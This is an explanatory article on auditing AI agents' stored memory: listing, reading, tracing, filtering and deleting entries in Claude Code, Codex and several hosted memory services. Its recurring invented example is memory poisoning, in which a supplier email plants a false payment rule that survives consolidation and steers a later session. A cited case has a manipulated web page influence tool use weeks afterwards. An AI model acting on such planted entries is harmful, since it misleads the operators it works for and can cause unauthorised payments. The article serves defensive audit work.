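# Auditing the memory of AI agents: listing, reading, filtering and deleting stored entries

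## What agent memory is and what an audit of it must answer

Agent memory is the information that an AI agent keeps from one session and can use in a later one. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or paying an invoice, and works with the results. A session is one continuous run or conversation of the agent. The information kept after a session ends makes up the agent's memory store, which may consist of files, database records, summaries or past transcripts. Each separately stored item is an entry. With memory, a programmer doesn't have to explain a project again every morning, and a company's agent can use a supplier's terms throughout weeks of work.

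Memory also makes mistakes last longer. A false sentence usually does damage only in the conversation where it appears, but once it is in a memory store it can come back in any later session, long after everyone has forgotten that conversation. In an audit of agent memory, the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for what it does) checks what the store holds and what the agent will receive from it.

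### Why a model needs a store

A language model computes each reply from its weights, the numbers that training produced, and its context, the text it receives for that reply. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so a conversation does not change the model. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, the interface is stateless, so the application must send the whole conversation again with every request. That text is the model's only record of the conversation, and it can include earlier replies that Claude never wrote. A beta feature lets the service store a conversation between requests, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

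A larger context window does not change this. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer window improves recall within a session but does not carry its contents into the next. Software has to save the text and put it back. According to *Agent memory*, a reference page from the developer conference organiser AI Engineer, a stored note can inform a model's choice only if some representation of it enters the input to that call. An auditor who can read the context can therefore read what the store contributes to a decision.

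Not all agent memory is kept as text. Further training changes the model's weights, and Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents* that nobody can delete a fact from a weight matrix the way they can drop a row from a database. Some systems also save the model's intermediate numerical state and reuse it. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which decisions could differ depending on whether such a state was reused or recomputed from the same visible text, so an auditor who read only the text would have missed something. Memory kept as text, as in the memory files of the coding agent Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw, avoids both difficulties.

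### What a store holds

The word "memory" covers several kinds of material, and they differ in how much evidence they preserve.

| Kind | What it contains | Who or what usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The exchange in order, often with the agent's tool calls and their results | The software that runs the agent |
| Extracted fact | One claim drawn from a session for reuse | The model or a separate extraction program |
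| Summary | A shorter text that stands in for several entries or transcripts | A model, during a session or in the background |
| Instruction file | Standing rules for the agent's work | People |
| Search index | Keywords or numerical codes by which software finds entries | Indexing software |

A transcript stays closest to what happened. Extraction adds interpretation, so an entry can be wrong before it is stored. AI Engineer recounts how an assistant turned Shlok Khemani's conversations about choosing between Thailand and Turkey into a profile that listed visits to both, though he had never been to Turkey. Even a search that retrieves the profile correctly will return that error. A summary is a derived entry, meaning one made from other entries or transcripts, and it takes the reader one step further from the evidence. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), warns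 that a mistaken conclusion can survive in a summary after the supporting material has left the agent's active context.

Instruction files raise a different problem, that of authority. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic distinguishes instruction files written by people from notes that Claude writes itself based on corrections and preferences. Material from both enters the context at the start of a conversation, and Claude treats it as context, not enforced configuration. AAIF argues that a convention approved by a project's maintainers deserves a different status from something an agent inferred while working, and that storing the two without a clear distinction lets an observation gain too much authority.

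The kinds of memory are also kept and updated on different schedules. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set retention period but keeps memory files until Claude or the user edits or deletes them, so a note can remain after the only record of how it arose is gone. According to AI Engineer, OpenClaw's search keeps returning the old version of a corrected file until its index is rebuilt, although anyone who opens the file directly sees the correction.

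### One entry from session 12 to session 40

In an invented example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent reads an email from a supplier, Delta Parts, in session 12 and stores the sentence "Invoices from Delta Parts need no purchase order". A purchase order is the buyer's record that somebody approved a purchase, and the firm normally matches each invoice against one before it pays. The email may have described a real exception for one urgent delivery, or somebody may have planted the sentence, and the stored text would be the same in either case. Planting it would be memory poisoning, which means getting a harmful or false entry into a store so that it influences later sessions.

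For Lin and colleagues, the central question at this first step, when a memory is written, is whether the system authenticates the source and checks its authority, or lets outside content enter memory as though the user had endorsed it. Here the agent didn't record who made the remark or on what occasion, so a remark that may have concerned only one delivery now covers every invoice.

How much a store can lose becomes clearer from the full record that Ding and colleagues propose for each item:

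$$s = \langle v, a, c, m, p, r, k, \tau \rangle$$

Here *v* is the content itself, *a* is the authority that permits it to influence an action, and *c* is its scope, meaning the users, tasks and period it covers. *m* records whether and how the item may change, and *p* records its provenance, meaning its sources and the transformations behind it. *r* is a handle that links the item to the decisions it influenced, *k* records whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act, and *τ* is a logical timestamp that orders the item in time. According to the survey, most memory systems represent only *v* explicitly. In the Delta Parts case, *p* should point to the email and *k* should be "evidence", because a supplier's statement about the buyer's own controls is a claim that somebody has to check. If both fields are empty, the claim looks like company policy.

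That night a background program condenses recent entries into a summary and copies the line without its source. Merging, rewriting or summarising entries into derived ones is called consolidation. OpenClaw's documentation page *Dreaming* describes an optional feature, off by default, in which a background process moves material from short-term records into long-term memory. According to OpenClaw, the early phases sort recent notes and session transcripts and reflect on recurring themes, and only the third and last phase writes to the long-term file. The process also produces a report that people can read. The invented program at the manufacturer produces no report. From the next morning the store holds the claim twice, and a reviewer might take the second copy as confirmation. AI Engineer compares this to citing both a test report and a project note that quotes it, when there was only one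 test.

When session 40 starts weeks later, a loading rule automatically decides which entries enter the context before the agent does any work. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever limit comes first, and Claude opens the more detailed files later if it needs them. Other systems rank entries by their similarity to the task. The manufacturer's rule picks the summary, so the sentence about Delta Parts enters the context alongside the firm's own instructions, and the agent may pay an invoice for something nobody ordered. Lin and colleagues describe a similar delayed effect, in which an agent summarises a manipulated web page into memory and the entry influences its use of a tool days or weeks later. A filter that examines one exchange at a time cannot link the web page to the later tool use.

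If the operator now finds and deletes the entry from session 12, the copy in the summary and the transcript containing the email both remain. The next nightly run could extract the claim from the transcript again; AI Engineer confirms that a retained chat can bring back a deleted memory in this way. Deleting the entry also does not reverse any invoice payment that an earlier session made based on it.

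### The audit questions

An audit is most useful just before session 40 starts, when the false rule is in the store but has not yet reached the agent. The operator then needs answers to six questions.

1. **Which sessions and entries exist?** This calls for enumeration, a list of every session and entry in the store with none left out. An operator who sees only the summary will miss the original entry, and one who sees only original entries will miss the copy. The other five checks run over the items on this list, so an omission here weakens them all.

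2. **What exactly do they say?** The operator needs a raw-text view, a display of the stored or loaded text itself. A screen that reports "payment terms for three suppliers" would hide the sentence about purchase orders. Small differences of wording count too. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which agents' notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had, and in which editing the notes reduced the agents' later reliance on the claim.

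3. **Where did they come from?** Provenance (source, session, author and time) separates a rule from the finance department from a remark by a supplier. Nobody can count on reconstructing it afterwards. Ding and colleagues stress that when a system fails to record origins at the time of writing, an auditor can inspect only the present value of an entry and has no lineage to follow.

4. **Which of them will load, and why?** A store may hold thousands of entries, and the few that enter every session deserve attention first. An operator who sees the context of session 40 knows about session 40. To say anything about session 41, the operator has to know the loading rule.

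5. **Can the operator remove one before it loads?** Deletion before load means taking an entry out after the system has stored it and before any later session receives it. It requires some interval in which a person or a program can look, and a deletion that takes effect within that interval. If the removal arrives after session 40 has begun, the audit may only explain a payment.

6. **Did the removal work?** A correct answer from the agent proves little, because the entry may still be there and simply not have come up. AI Engineer suggests a stricter test: pause a program that is about to write to memory, delete the source it has already read, let the program resume, and then inspect what it stored. For Delta Parts, the operator would search the store for the sentence, run the nightly summary once more and read what session 41 receives.

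AAIF asks for much the same information after something has gone wrong: what the agent retrieved, where it came from, when the system wrote it, and whether a newer entry had replaced it. Lin and colleagues set out five requirements for governing a store. Two of them, provenance visibility and verified forgetting, match the third and sixth questions. Two more, write authorisation and principal-scoped retrieval, are controls an operator would want in place before any audit. Principal-scoped retrieval limits each user or agent to the entries it may read. The fifth is rollback, which means restoring an earlier acceptable state of the store. An operator who can answer all six questions may still be unable to do this.

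### Whose audit it is

Other parties may also want to inspect the store. A user who makes a privacy request, for example, wants to know what it holds about them and may want it erased. The request covers any information about that person, even in entries that no session will ever load. The sentence about Delta Parts names nobody, so the manufacturer could answer every privacy request in full and still leave the false rule in place. Conversely, an operator might judge an employee's home address harmless to the agent's work, while the employee has good reason to want it deleted.

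The provider, which supplies the model or hosts the store, may run an internal review for abuse, faults or security problems. Its staff may see logs and background processes that the operator cannot. They can find a defect that affects thousands of customers, but they are less likely to notice that one manufacturer requires purchase orders, because only the manufacturer knows its own rules. The operator therefore cannot leave the six questions to the provider, although answering them may require records that the provider keeps.

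### How much attention the problem has had

Researchers have worked more on building up memory than on controlling it. In a June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on always-on agents, their term for agents whose behaviour depends on state from earlier interactions, whether or not they run continuously. A work could count under several headings. Retrieval appears in 269 works, writing in 200, auditing in 88, forgetting in 66 and rollback in 27. The survey also tracks six properties, the rarest of which is authority, the question of what entitles a stored item to influence an action. It appears in 72 works.

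The paper presents these figures as scoping estimates, not a census, and the coding may contain some errors. On a blind sample of 236 works, agreement between coders was 0.82 for the stages of memory and 0.74 for the properties. The direction of the finding seems more reliable than the exact numbers, because most of the search rounds deliberately looked for work on governance, deletion and recovery, and such work was still in the minority. The gap has been narrowing, with the share of works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rising from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, though the 2026 count is incomplete. The figures count research papers, and a product may well offer a delete button that no paper discusses. Still, they suggest that an operator who wants to know whether such a button works will find less research than one who wants better recall.

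There are four main views on how operators should answer an audit's questions. Some people favour plain files, which anyone can open, search and delete with ordinary tools. Others prefer a managed store that gives each entry an identifier, a version history and a log of changes. A third group would leave memory to the provider, which keeps and summarises it for the operator. A fourth group thinks operators should trace which entries went into a decision and test how the agent behaves with and without them, as well as reading the store.

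Their advocates disagree on five questions: whether the visible list shows everything the system has stored, whether an operator can know what will load, whether reviewers and filters can find harmful or outdated entries, whether deleting an entry ends its effect, and whether a store can keep a full history and still erase entries.

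## The case for memory kept as plain files

People who favour plain files argue that operators can audit them with tools they already have. If memory is text on a disk the operator controls, a folder listing shows what exists, a text editor shows the exact wording, and a search program finds one phrase among thousands of files. The operator can see what changed by comparing today's folder with last week's backup, and can remove an entry by deleting a file or a line. The agent's supplier doesn't have to build an audit screen or answer a request. In the Delta Parts example, one search for "purchase order" would find the note from session 12, the nightly summary and the transcript containing the email, as long as all three were files on the machine.

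### How Claude Code lays out its files

Claude Code keeps its instructions and notes as Markdown, which is plain text with a few marks for headings and lists. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the instruction files are named CLAUDE.md, and Claude's own notes come from a feature called auto memory, which is on by default. Claude Code also saves a transcript of each session. Project instructions usually sit in the repository, which is the project's folder plus the history of changes kept by a version-control program such as git.

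| Material | Usual location (`~` is the user's home folder) | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation-wide instructions | A system folder, such as `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux | IT staff |
| Project instructions | `CLAUDE.md` or `.claude/rules/` in the repository | The project team |
| Personal instructions | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, or `CLAUDE.local.md` for one project | The user |
| Auto memory | `~/.claude/projects/<project>/memory/` | Claude |
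| Memory of subagents (helper agents) | `~/.claude/agent-memory/` | The subagents |
| Transcripts | `~/.claude/projects/<project>/<session-id>.jsonl` | Claude Code |

The auto memory folder contains one file per note and an index, `MEMORY.md`, with a line for each note. Claude labels each note as one of four types: information about the user, feedback on its work, project decisions, or pointers to outside sources. A `modified` field gives the time of the last write. When a user types `/memory` in a session, Claude Code lists the instruction files and offers to open the notes folder, where the user can read, edit or delete any file.

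### Memory files for other agents

Anthropic's *Memory tool* offers a similar arrangement to developers who build their own agents on Claude. Claude requests an operation on a folder called `/memories`, and the developer's program carries it out and returns the result. The six commands are `view`, which lists a folder or shows a file; `create`, which makes a file; `str_replace` and `insert`, which edit one; `delete`; and `rename`.

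Every write passes through the developer's program, which can log the session, user and time, save the old text before changing it, or refuse the write. The developer has to add these features, since the commands keep no earlier versions. These features matter most with `create`, because one call can erase an earlier note if the developer allows overwriting and saves no copy. Anthropic tells Claude that `create` may overwrite an existing file, but its reference design returns an error instead, and Anthropic accepts either behaviour.

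An auditor is safer listing the storage directly than relying on the agent's own `view` command, which in the recommended design goes only two levels deep and leaves out hidden files. `/memories` is only a prefix, and if a developer has mapped it onto database keys instead of files, the operator needs database tools to read the entries. Local storage also doesn't keep the notes from the provider, because the text of any file that Claude reads goes to Anthropic with the next request.

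### An audit of the folder

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent runs on Claude Code, and its operator wants to know whether any file excuses a supplier from purchase orders. The audit starts with a list of sessions, which the operator can open with `claude --resume`. This session picker shows sessions from the current working copy of the project, and Ctrl+A widens the list to every project on the machine. Each row gives a name or summary, the time since the last activity, the git branch and the file size.

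The picker omits some of the transcript files in a project's folder, although Pearce's *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* describes it as listing them all. According to Anthropic's documentation, it leaves out sessions started with `claude -p` (the usual way for scripts to run Claude Code), sessions created with the Agent SDK (Anthropic's library for building agents), and sessions whose first prompt was the `/loop` command. Many of these will be automated runs that nobody watched. If a nightly script starts the purchasing agent, session 12 won't appear in the picker. The desktop app, the web version and the extension for the VS Code editor also keep their own session lists.

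The operator should therefore list the files themselves and search them:

```
find ~/.claude/projects -name "*.jsonl"
grep -ril "purchase order" ~/.claude .
```

The first command prints the location of every saved transcript, and the second lists every file in Claude Code's folder and the current project that contains the phrase. If the operator has moved the notes with a setting, the search has to include the new location. Transcripts store each event as a line of structured data. Anthropic warns that this format is internal and can change with any release, so a script that depends on it may break, but a search for a short phrase usually still works. To get a readable copy of one conversation, the operator can resume it by its identifier and type `/export`.

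Suppose the search finds the false sentence in a note. The fields that Anthropic describes give the note's type and when it last changed, but not the session it came from. The operator can often find that session through the transcripts, which record file contents and commands that passed through the agent's tools. Searching them for the note's file name should lead to the session that wrote it, and from there to the email. The transcript can also contain the instruction files that Claude Code sent to the model, so the operator can check what an earlier session received.

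This works only while the transcript exists, and Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. Willison (2025), who had accumulated 379 megabytes of session logs, called this a nasty default and published a setting that delays deletion for 274 years. According to Anthropic, transcripts are unencrypted and include any password that a tool read, so a shorter extension would suit most operators. A user can also turn transcripts off, which leaves nothing to search.

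The next step is to compare the current files with a backup. Claude edits its notes in place, so the current file may show only the latest wording. A backup can also reveal missing entries. Before version 2.1.228, Claude Code's automatic clean-up could mistake folders inside the memory directory for session data and delete old files in them. Someone reading only the remaining notes would have had no reason to suspect a loss.

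To remove the false rule, the operator deletes the note and its line in the index, deals with any copies, and repeats the search. Running `/context all` in a new session then shows which memory files it loaded. Sessions already open keep the old text in their context, and a resumed session restores its saved conversation, so the operator should close open sessions and check resumed ones. The command `claude purge` deletes a whole project's transcripts and notes after printing its full plan and asking for confirmation. That is far more than removing one sentence requires, but the preview is useful for seeing what the project has left on the machine.

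### Many machines, many writers

The audit above covered one computer. Auto memory stays on the machine that wrote it, so a firm with twenty developers has twenty sets of notes on the same project, and a false note may exist on only one laptop. Someone has to collect the folders before anyone can search them together. An administrator can make this easier by centrally setting the notes' location to a folder that the firm already backs up. Anthropic's *Persist sessions to external storage* describes an adapter that copies transcripts from agents built with its SDK to a shared store or database. An auditor could search those copies in one place, but would still have to collect the notes separately. An operator who centralizes files in these ways is already doing part of the work of running a managed store.

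Anyone else who gains access to the disk can use the same ordinary tools. Only the operating system's file permissions protect Claude Code's transcripts. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the documentation for a Codex feature, warned that other programs on the computer could read the feature's memory files. A program that can also write to such a folder can plant an entry without interacting with the agent. Comparing the file with a backup would reveal the new line, but the file wouldn't show who added it.

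### Whether Codex keeps versions and sources

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a harder case because a background process rewrites its memory files. The files are stored under `~/.codex/memories/`, and the feature is off by default, according to OpenAI's user documentation, *Memories*. Users can inspect the files, but OpenAI calls them generated state and advises against relying on hand edits as the main way to control them.

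OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), a technical description kept with the source code, shows the reason for that advice. Once a session has been idle for long enough, a model extracts a detailed memory and a short summary from it, and the program saves both in a local database. When a later session starts, the program writes a limited number of these records to files, choosing the most used first. A second model then consolidates these files into a handbook and a shorter overview. If an operator deletes a false sentence from the handbook, the database record remains, and a later consolidation may restore the sentence. Ranking by use could also help a false entry survive if the agent keeps consulting it. *Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现*, a Chinese-language guide to the settings, explains that the reset option clears both the database records and the memory folders but leaves the saved sessions.

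After looking at version 0.147.0, Vaughan criticises this design in *Always-On Agents and the Governance Gap*, saying that consolidation overwrites the memory files without keeping versions and that memories have no link to the session they came from. OpenAI's material largely supports the first criticism and contradicts the second.

In discussing versions, Vaughan overlooks a git folder inside the memory directory. Before each consolidation, Codex compares the current files with a baseline, their state after the last successful run, and gives the model the differences. After a successful run, it removes the list of differences and then resets the baseline, so that deleted text doesn't survive in the list or in leftover git data. Between runs, an operator could use the baseline to check whether anyone had altered a file. But once a bad consolidation has succeeded, the documented design leaves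 no earlier version to restore. Vaughan recommends regular git commits in the same folder, which looks risky because Codex manages that git data and might discard the operator's commits at the next reset. Vaughan's other suggestion, a nightly archive in a separate folder, avoids this problem.

OpenAI's code and prompts contradict the second criticism. A code change titled *memories* adds the name of the session summary to the header of each extracted memory, which also lists the thread (OpenAI's word for a saved conversation), the time of the last update and the working folder. *Memory Writing Agent*, a user's copy of the consolidation prompt from April 2026, requires the model to list the summary file, transcript path and update time under every task in the handbook, along with the thread identifier if there is one. When a session drops out of the selection, the model must use these links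 to find and delete the passages that only that session supported.

Still, these links depend on a model following instructions. In its technical description, OpenAI mentions no separate check that each link is present and correct, and the prompt requires a task reference for general advice drawn from several tasks only when one would be useful. Even a correct link leads only to a session, so the operator must still read the transcript to learn whether a claim came from the user or from a supplier's email. The description dates from April 2026, about three months before the release that Vaughan reviewed, and in another copy OpenAI describes a comparison of the selected sessions that uses no git baseline. An operator should check the installed version before relying on either account.

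Codex has a setting that excludes sessions that used web search or certain external tools from memory generation. In the Delta Parts case, if the agent had read the supplier's email through such a tool, this setting would have kept session 12 from producing a memory. However, it also prevents the agent from saving useful lessons from those sessions.

New kinds of material are also entering the folder. Vaughan (2026), in *Computer History*, reports that OpenAI replaced Chronicle, which used screen captures, with a feature that turns clicks, keystrokes and switches between apps on a Mac into Markdown memory files. An entry may therefore come from something the user did outside any conversation with an agent, and searching the transcripts might not reveal its source. Conversations may also be stored somewhere other than the disk, since OpenAI says that the Codex chats of users signed in to ChatGPT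 stay in their accounts until the users delete them.

### Keeping only what a person has reviewed

A stricter version of the plain-file view would eliminate automatic notes. The essay *Coding Agents Do Not Need Personal Memory* argues that a coding agent works on a team's codebase, so the facts worth keeping are about the code. If the agent learns from each developer separately, two developers' preferences may conflict, a contractor may carry habits from one client to the next, and a departing employee's notes may vanish or keep influencing colleagues. The essay recommends keeping lasting knowledge in the repository, in instruction files and records of design decisions.

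Every change to those files would go through a pull request, where a colleague reviews it before it joins the shared version. An agent may draft the text, but a person has to approve it. Git then records who changed each line and when, and can restore an earlier version. If the purchasing agent had worked this way, it would have had to propose the sentence about Delta Parts as a company rule, and a reviewer from finance could have asked who authorised it. Automatic notes don't require this review, so the sentence could go unseen until session 40.

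OpenAI tells Codex users to keep required team guidance in AGENTS.md, an instruction file that several coding agents read, or in other documents in the repository, and to treat memories as an aid to recall. A team that wants Claude Code to rely only on reviewed files can switch off auto memory for a project. Personal instruction files would still load without a colleague's review, so the team would need a rule for those too. Anthropic's `/doctor prompt-audit` command has Claude check instruction files for contradictions and references to files that no longer exist. Claude proposes edits and makes them only if the user agrees. The command doesn't cover auto memory by default.

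Review has drawbacks. An agent without automatic notes will repeat a mistake in new sessions until somebody writes the correction down. A reviewer can also approve a false rule, and the essay draws on its author's experience with teams without measuring how often review catches false rules. The model may not follow even a correct rule, because it reads the file only as context. To block any payment that lacks a purchase order, regardless of what the agent decides, the manufacturer needs a check in its payment software or a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a fixed point.

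The essay limits its argument to coding. It acknowledges that a customer support agent has to remember which remedies a caller has already tried, and that nobody would open a pull request to record them. It also predicts that manual upkeep will break down as facts change more often. A purchasing agent falls between these cases. Its rule on purchase orders may stay the same for years and belongs in a reviewed file, but prices and delivery dates for hundreds of suppliers can change every day.

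## The case for a managed store with records, versions and logs

The manufacturer in the Delta Parts example may have one purchasing agent today and thirty next year, working for buyers in several offices. Two agents might correct the same price within a minute of each other, and an auditor might later ask which of them wrote the current figure. With loose files, the firm would have to build identifiers that survive a renamed file, rules about which agent may write where, protection against simultaneous edits, and a record of every change. A managed store supplies these as a service. It keeps each entry as a record that people and programs access through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of calls for listing, reading and changing records.

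Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announces a managed store that offers businesses scoped permissions, an audit log, rollback and export. One customer, the online retailer Rakuten, reports 97% fewer first-pass errors and says that its agents' learning stays under its control because the memory is observable. Anthropic doesn't say how the error figure was measured, and the figure concerns performance rather than auditing. *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!*, a post on Google's developer forum, makes the argument about auditing more clearly. It compares an entry's history to a file's history in git, and argues that without that history an operator can only guess whether a fact came from a single chat or from many.

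### How Anthropic's memory stores work

Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents built on Claude. Its memory feature entered public beta on 23 April 2026, according to *Claude Managed Agents*, a third-party guide. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store as a collection of text documents, called memories, that belongs to one workspace in a customer's account. During a session, each attached store appears to the agent as a folder under `/mnt/memory/`, which it works on with ordinary file tools. The operator manages the same documents as records through the API or a web console.

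Daily work with the store uses five calls. `list` returns the memories in a store or in one of its folders, and `retrieve` returns the full text of one memory. `create` adds a memory and never overwrites an existing one, `update` changes a memory's text, path or both, and `delete` removes it. Every memory has an identifier as well as a path, so an auditor can still follow it after someone renames it.

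With an update, the caller can also send a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the text the caller last read. If someone else has changed the text since then, the hashes differ and the service rejects the update. According to Anthropic's announcement, several agents can share a store without overwriting each other. However, the documented check applies to API calls, whereas agents write through the folder, and Anthropic doesn't explain what happens when two agents edit the same file there. The third-party guide treats this as a risk and suggests giving each agent thread its own store.

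When developers create a session, they choose up to eight stores for it and make each one read-write (the default) or read-only. The file system rejects any write to a read-only store. The manufacturer could keep its purchasing rules in a read-only store that the finance department maintains, and supplier prices in a read-write one. Session 12 then could not have changed the rule on purchase orders, but it could still have written the sentence about Delta Parts among the prices. Session 40 might read both the rule and that sentence.

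A store cannot be detached from a running session, so an operator who finds a bad entry mid-session has to correct the entry or stop the session.

### Tracing the Delta Parts entry

Every change to a memory creates a version, which records the kind of change (created, modified or deleted), the time, the path, the text and the writer. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists four kinds of writer: an agent's session, an API key, a human user and a service account (an identity for a program). Operators can filter a store's versions by memory, session, API key, service account, date or kind of change, according to Anthropic's *메모리 버전 목록 조회*, the Korean edition of a reference page.

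Finding the false sentence takes more work than with plain files, because Anthropic documents no call that searches the text of a store. A script has to fetch every memory and search the text locally. The list call omits the text by default and returns at most 20 memories at a time when asked to include it, so a store at its limit of 10,000 memories takes 500 calls. The third-party guide gives a limit of 600 read requests a minute, which would allow all 500 calls within a minute, so the extra work is minor.

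Once the operator has found the entry, its version history is much more useful than anything in a folder of notes. The first version shows that session 12 wrote it, and the events of that session should include the supplier's email. Anthropic keeps these session transcripts until the customer deletes them. The operator can then list every version that session 12 wrote, which brings up any other entries based on the same email. The version call covers one store at a time, so the operator repeats it for each attached store.

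This attribution goes only as far as the session. Anthropic cautions that it identifies who made the write, not who is ultimately responsible, so the operator has to look up the session to learn who started it. If five people share an API key, the key's identifier doesn't show which of them used it. As with Codex, somebody still has to read the session to learn whether the claim came from a buyer or a supplier.

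### How long the history lasts

Anthropic's documentation confirms the retention rules given in the third-party guide. The store keeps each version for 30 days after it is written, and it keeps the recent versions of an existing memory regardless of age. Anthropic doesn't state how many versions count as recent. A purchasing rule that changes twice a year will probably keep a useful history. A price list that agents rewrite every day could lose the version that shows who created it, since session 40 may come more than 30 days after session 12.

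Deleting a memory leaves its earlier versions in place for the rest of their retention period. Deleting the whole store is different: Anthropic's *Memory Stores* confirms that its memories and versions then become irretrievable. Anyone with the right to delete a store can therefore delete the evidence with it. Anthropic advises customers who want a longer history to export the versions, and an export held elsewhere would also protect against this. (Operators can redact the text of an old version while keeping the record of who wrote it.)

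To roll back a memory, the operator retrieves the version they want and writes its text back as an update, or as a new memory if someone has deleted the original. The correction is saved as another version, so the history shows both the mistake and the repair. No single call rolls back a memory or returns an entire store to an earlier state. To restore a whole store, a script would have to find each memory's last version before the chosen time and write it back.

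Anthropic's consolidation feature, called dreaming, writes its results to a new store and leaves the original unchanged. Sessions see the new store only after the developer attaches it, so an operator can first compare the two and remove anything wrong. However, when an agent saves an ordinary note in a shared read-write store, the service synchronises it to the other sessions using that store without requiring approval. A cautious operator could have agents write to a separate store that no other session receives, then copy entries to the shared store after review.

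### How Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Neo4j differ

Google's Memory Bank became generally available in July 2026, according to *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026). Its model extracts facts from conversations and merges them with existing memories. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, each resulting revision preserves both the extracted fact and the merged text. In a case like Delta Parts, if the model extracted "this urgent delivery needs no purchase order" but the merged memory covers all invoices, the operator can see that the merge dropped the qualification. Developers can also filter revisions by data source if they have labeled the revisions themselves.

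Google has a dedicated rollback call and keeps revisions for 365 days by default, but after a memory is deleted, its revisions remain accessible for at most 48 hours. Consolidation can delete a memory when new information contradicts it, so if it wrongly removes one on a Friday evening, nobody can restore it from its revisions on Monday morning. Developers can also switch revisions off for a whole instance or a single request, so a gap in the history doesn't prove that nothing changed. Google's documentation is inconsistent about the default lifetime. According to Google's *Agent Platform API . reasoningEngines . memories*, revisions last until someone deletes them if the developer sets no expiry, so setting one explicitly is safer.

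Amazon Web Services (AWS) AgentCore Memory stores raw events, which belong to a session, and records that a model extracts from them. *ListMemoryRecords* returns each record's text, creation time and metadata, but no dedicated field for the source session. The operator deletes records with *DeleteMemoryRecord* and events with a separate call, *DeleteEvent*. AWS can also send a notice of each record's creation, update or deletion to a data stream in the customer's account. An operator who saves that stream has a list of changes that doesn't depend on the store's current contents.

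Microsoft's service, part of its Foundry platform, is still in preview. Microsoft's *List memory items* provides the full text of each item and when it was last updated, but not its source session or earlier versions. The company's blog post *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* describes a stricter design, in which an agent can only propose a fact for storage. A separate policy layer checks the fact's source, sensitivity and purpose, and can reject or quarantine it. There, the sentence about Delta Parts could be quarantined until someone in finance reviewed it. The post includes no test results, so it is unknown how often the policy layer would flag a sentence like this.

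Cloudflare's Agent Memory, which the company still describes as a private beta, divides memory into profiles, such as one per user or team. Through the Workers API, an operator can list a profile's memories, filter them by session and delete everything from one session. Each listed memory comes with a summary, and the operator has to fetch the full text separately. Cloudflare also offers a generated summary of a whole profile, but this does not replace reading the raw text. The API documentation lists no calls for version history or the original messages, although deleting a memory also deletes the messages linked to it.

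Neo4j, a graph database company, has the most explicit design for recording reads. Its *Privacy and audit* explains that the application can add a record after a sensitive read, giving the query, the user, the time and the number of results. Neo4j doesn't do this automatically because it would double the database traffic, so any read the developer forgets to record won't appear in these records. The standard fields include the number of results but not their identifiers, which a developer could add in the free metadata field. The hosted version lacks this function.

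Neo4j also warns that archiving a conversation doesn't delete it. The archive function adds a flag and a date but leaves the messages available for retrieval, so the supplier's email could still reach session 40 from an archived conversation. In Anthropic's service, archiving makes a store read-only, prevents new sessions from attaching it, and can't be undone. An operator who switches between the two products could easily misjudge what archiving does.

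The table compares the five hosted services using documentation from Anthropic, Google, AWS, Microsoft and Cloudflare. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank API quickstart* describes the bulk deletion, and AWS lists the contents of its traces. "Not stated" means the named pages don't describe the feature, though the service may still have it.

| | Anthropic | Google | AWS | Microsoft | Cloudflare |
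|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all entries | Per store | Per Memory Bank instance | Per namespace | Per scope, such as a user | Per profile |
| Read exact text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, one entry per call |
| Filter by session or source | Versions by session | Revisions by developer's label | Events by session; records by metadata | Not stated | By session |
| Version history | 30 days; recent versions of live entries longer | 365 days by default; up to 48 hours after deletion | Not stated; change notices available | Not stated | Not stated |
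| Log of reads | Tool events in each session | Off until the operator enables it | Traces without record identifiers | Traces of memory searches | Not stated |
| Delete one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delete traces exist; call not stated | Yes, with linked messages |
| Delete in bulk | Whole store | By filter, with a preview count | Batch call | Not stated | By session or profile |

### What the operator takes on trust

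An operator can compare a program's list with the files on a disk. With a hosted store, the operator has only the list the host returns, which depends on the caller's rights and filters. Anthropic leaves out archived stores unless the caller asks for them. Microsoft's *List memory stores* covers only the stores available to the caller. Cloudflare documents no call that lists profiles, so the operator has to know their names already. Requesting a profile that doesn't exist creates it, so a misspelt name would produce an empty profile that looks like a clean one.

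Operators can catch some of these errors by keeping their own log of writes and checking that each one appears in the list. This check won't reveal copies that the host keeps out of reach of the API. Operators who run Neo4j on their own servers have a better chance of finding such copies, because they can query the database directly.

Text can also reach the model from outside the list of memories. Anthropic puts each store's description, up to 1,024 characters, into the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), along with up to 4,096 characters of instructions for the session. The version history doesn't cover these fields. If somebody had added the Delta Parts exception to a store's description, every session using that store would have received it, and an auditor who read all the memories would have missed it.

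The other gap is in the record of what the agent read. A log of writes shows that session 12 stored the sentence, but the operator needs a different record to know whether the agent read it in session 40. In Anthropic's service that record is the session's event stream, where reads appear among other tool calls, and an operator may have to go through the output of a search command to see which lines it returned. Google always logs changes to memories but logs reads only if the customer turns that on, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*, which doesn't specify whether a log entry identifies the memories returned. AWS traces show the memory resource and namespace for a retrieval, but not the individual records.

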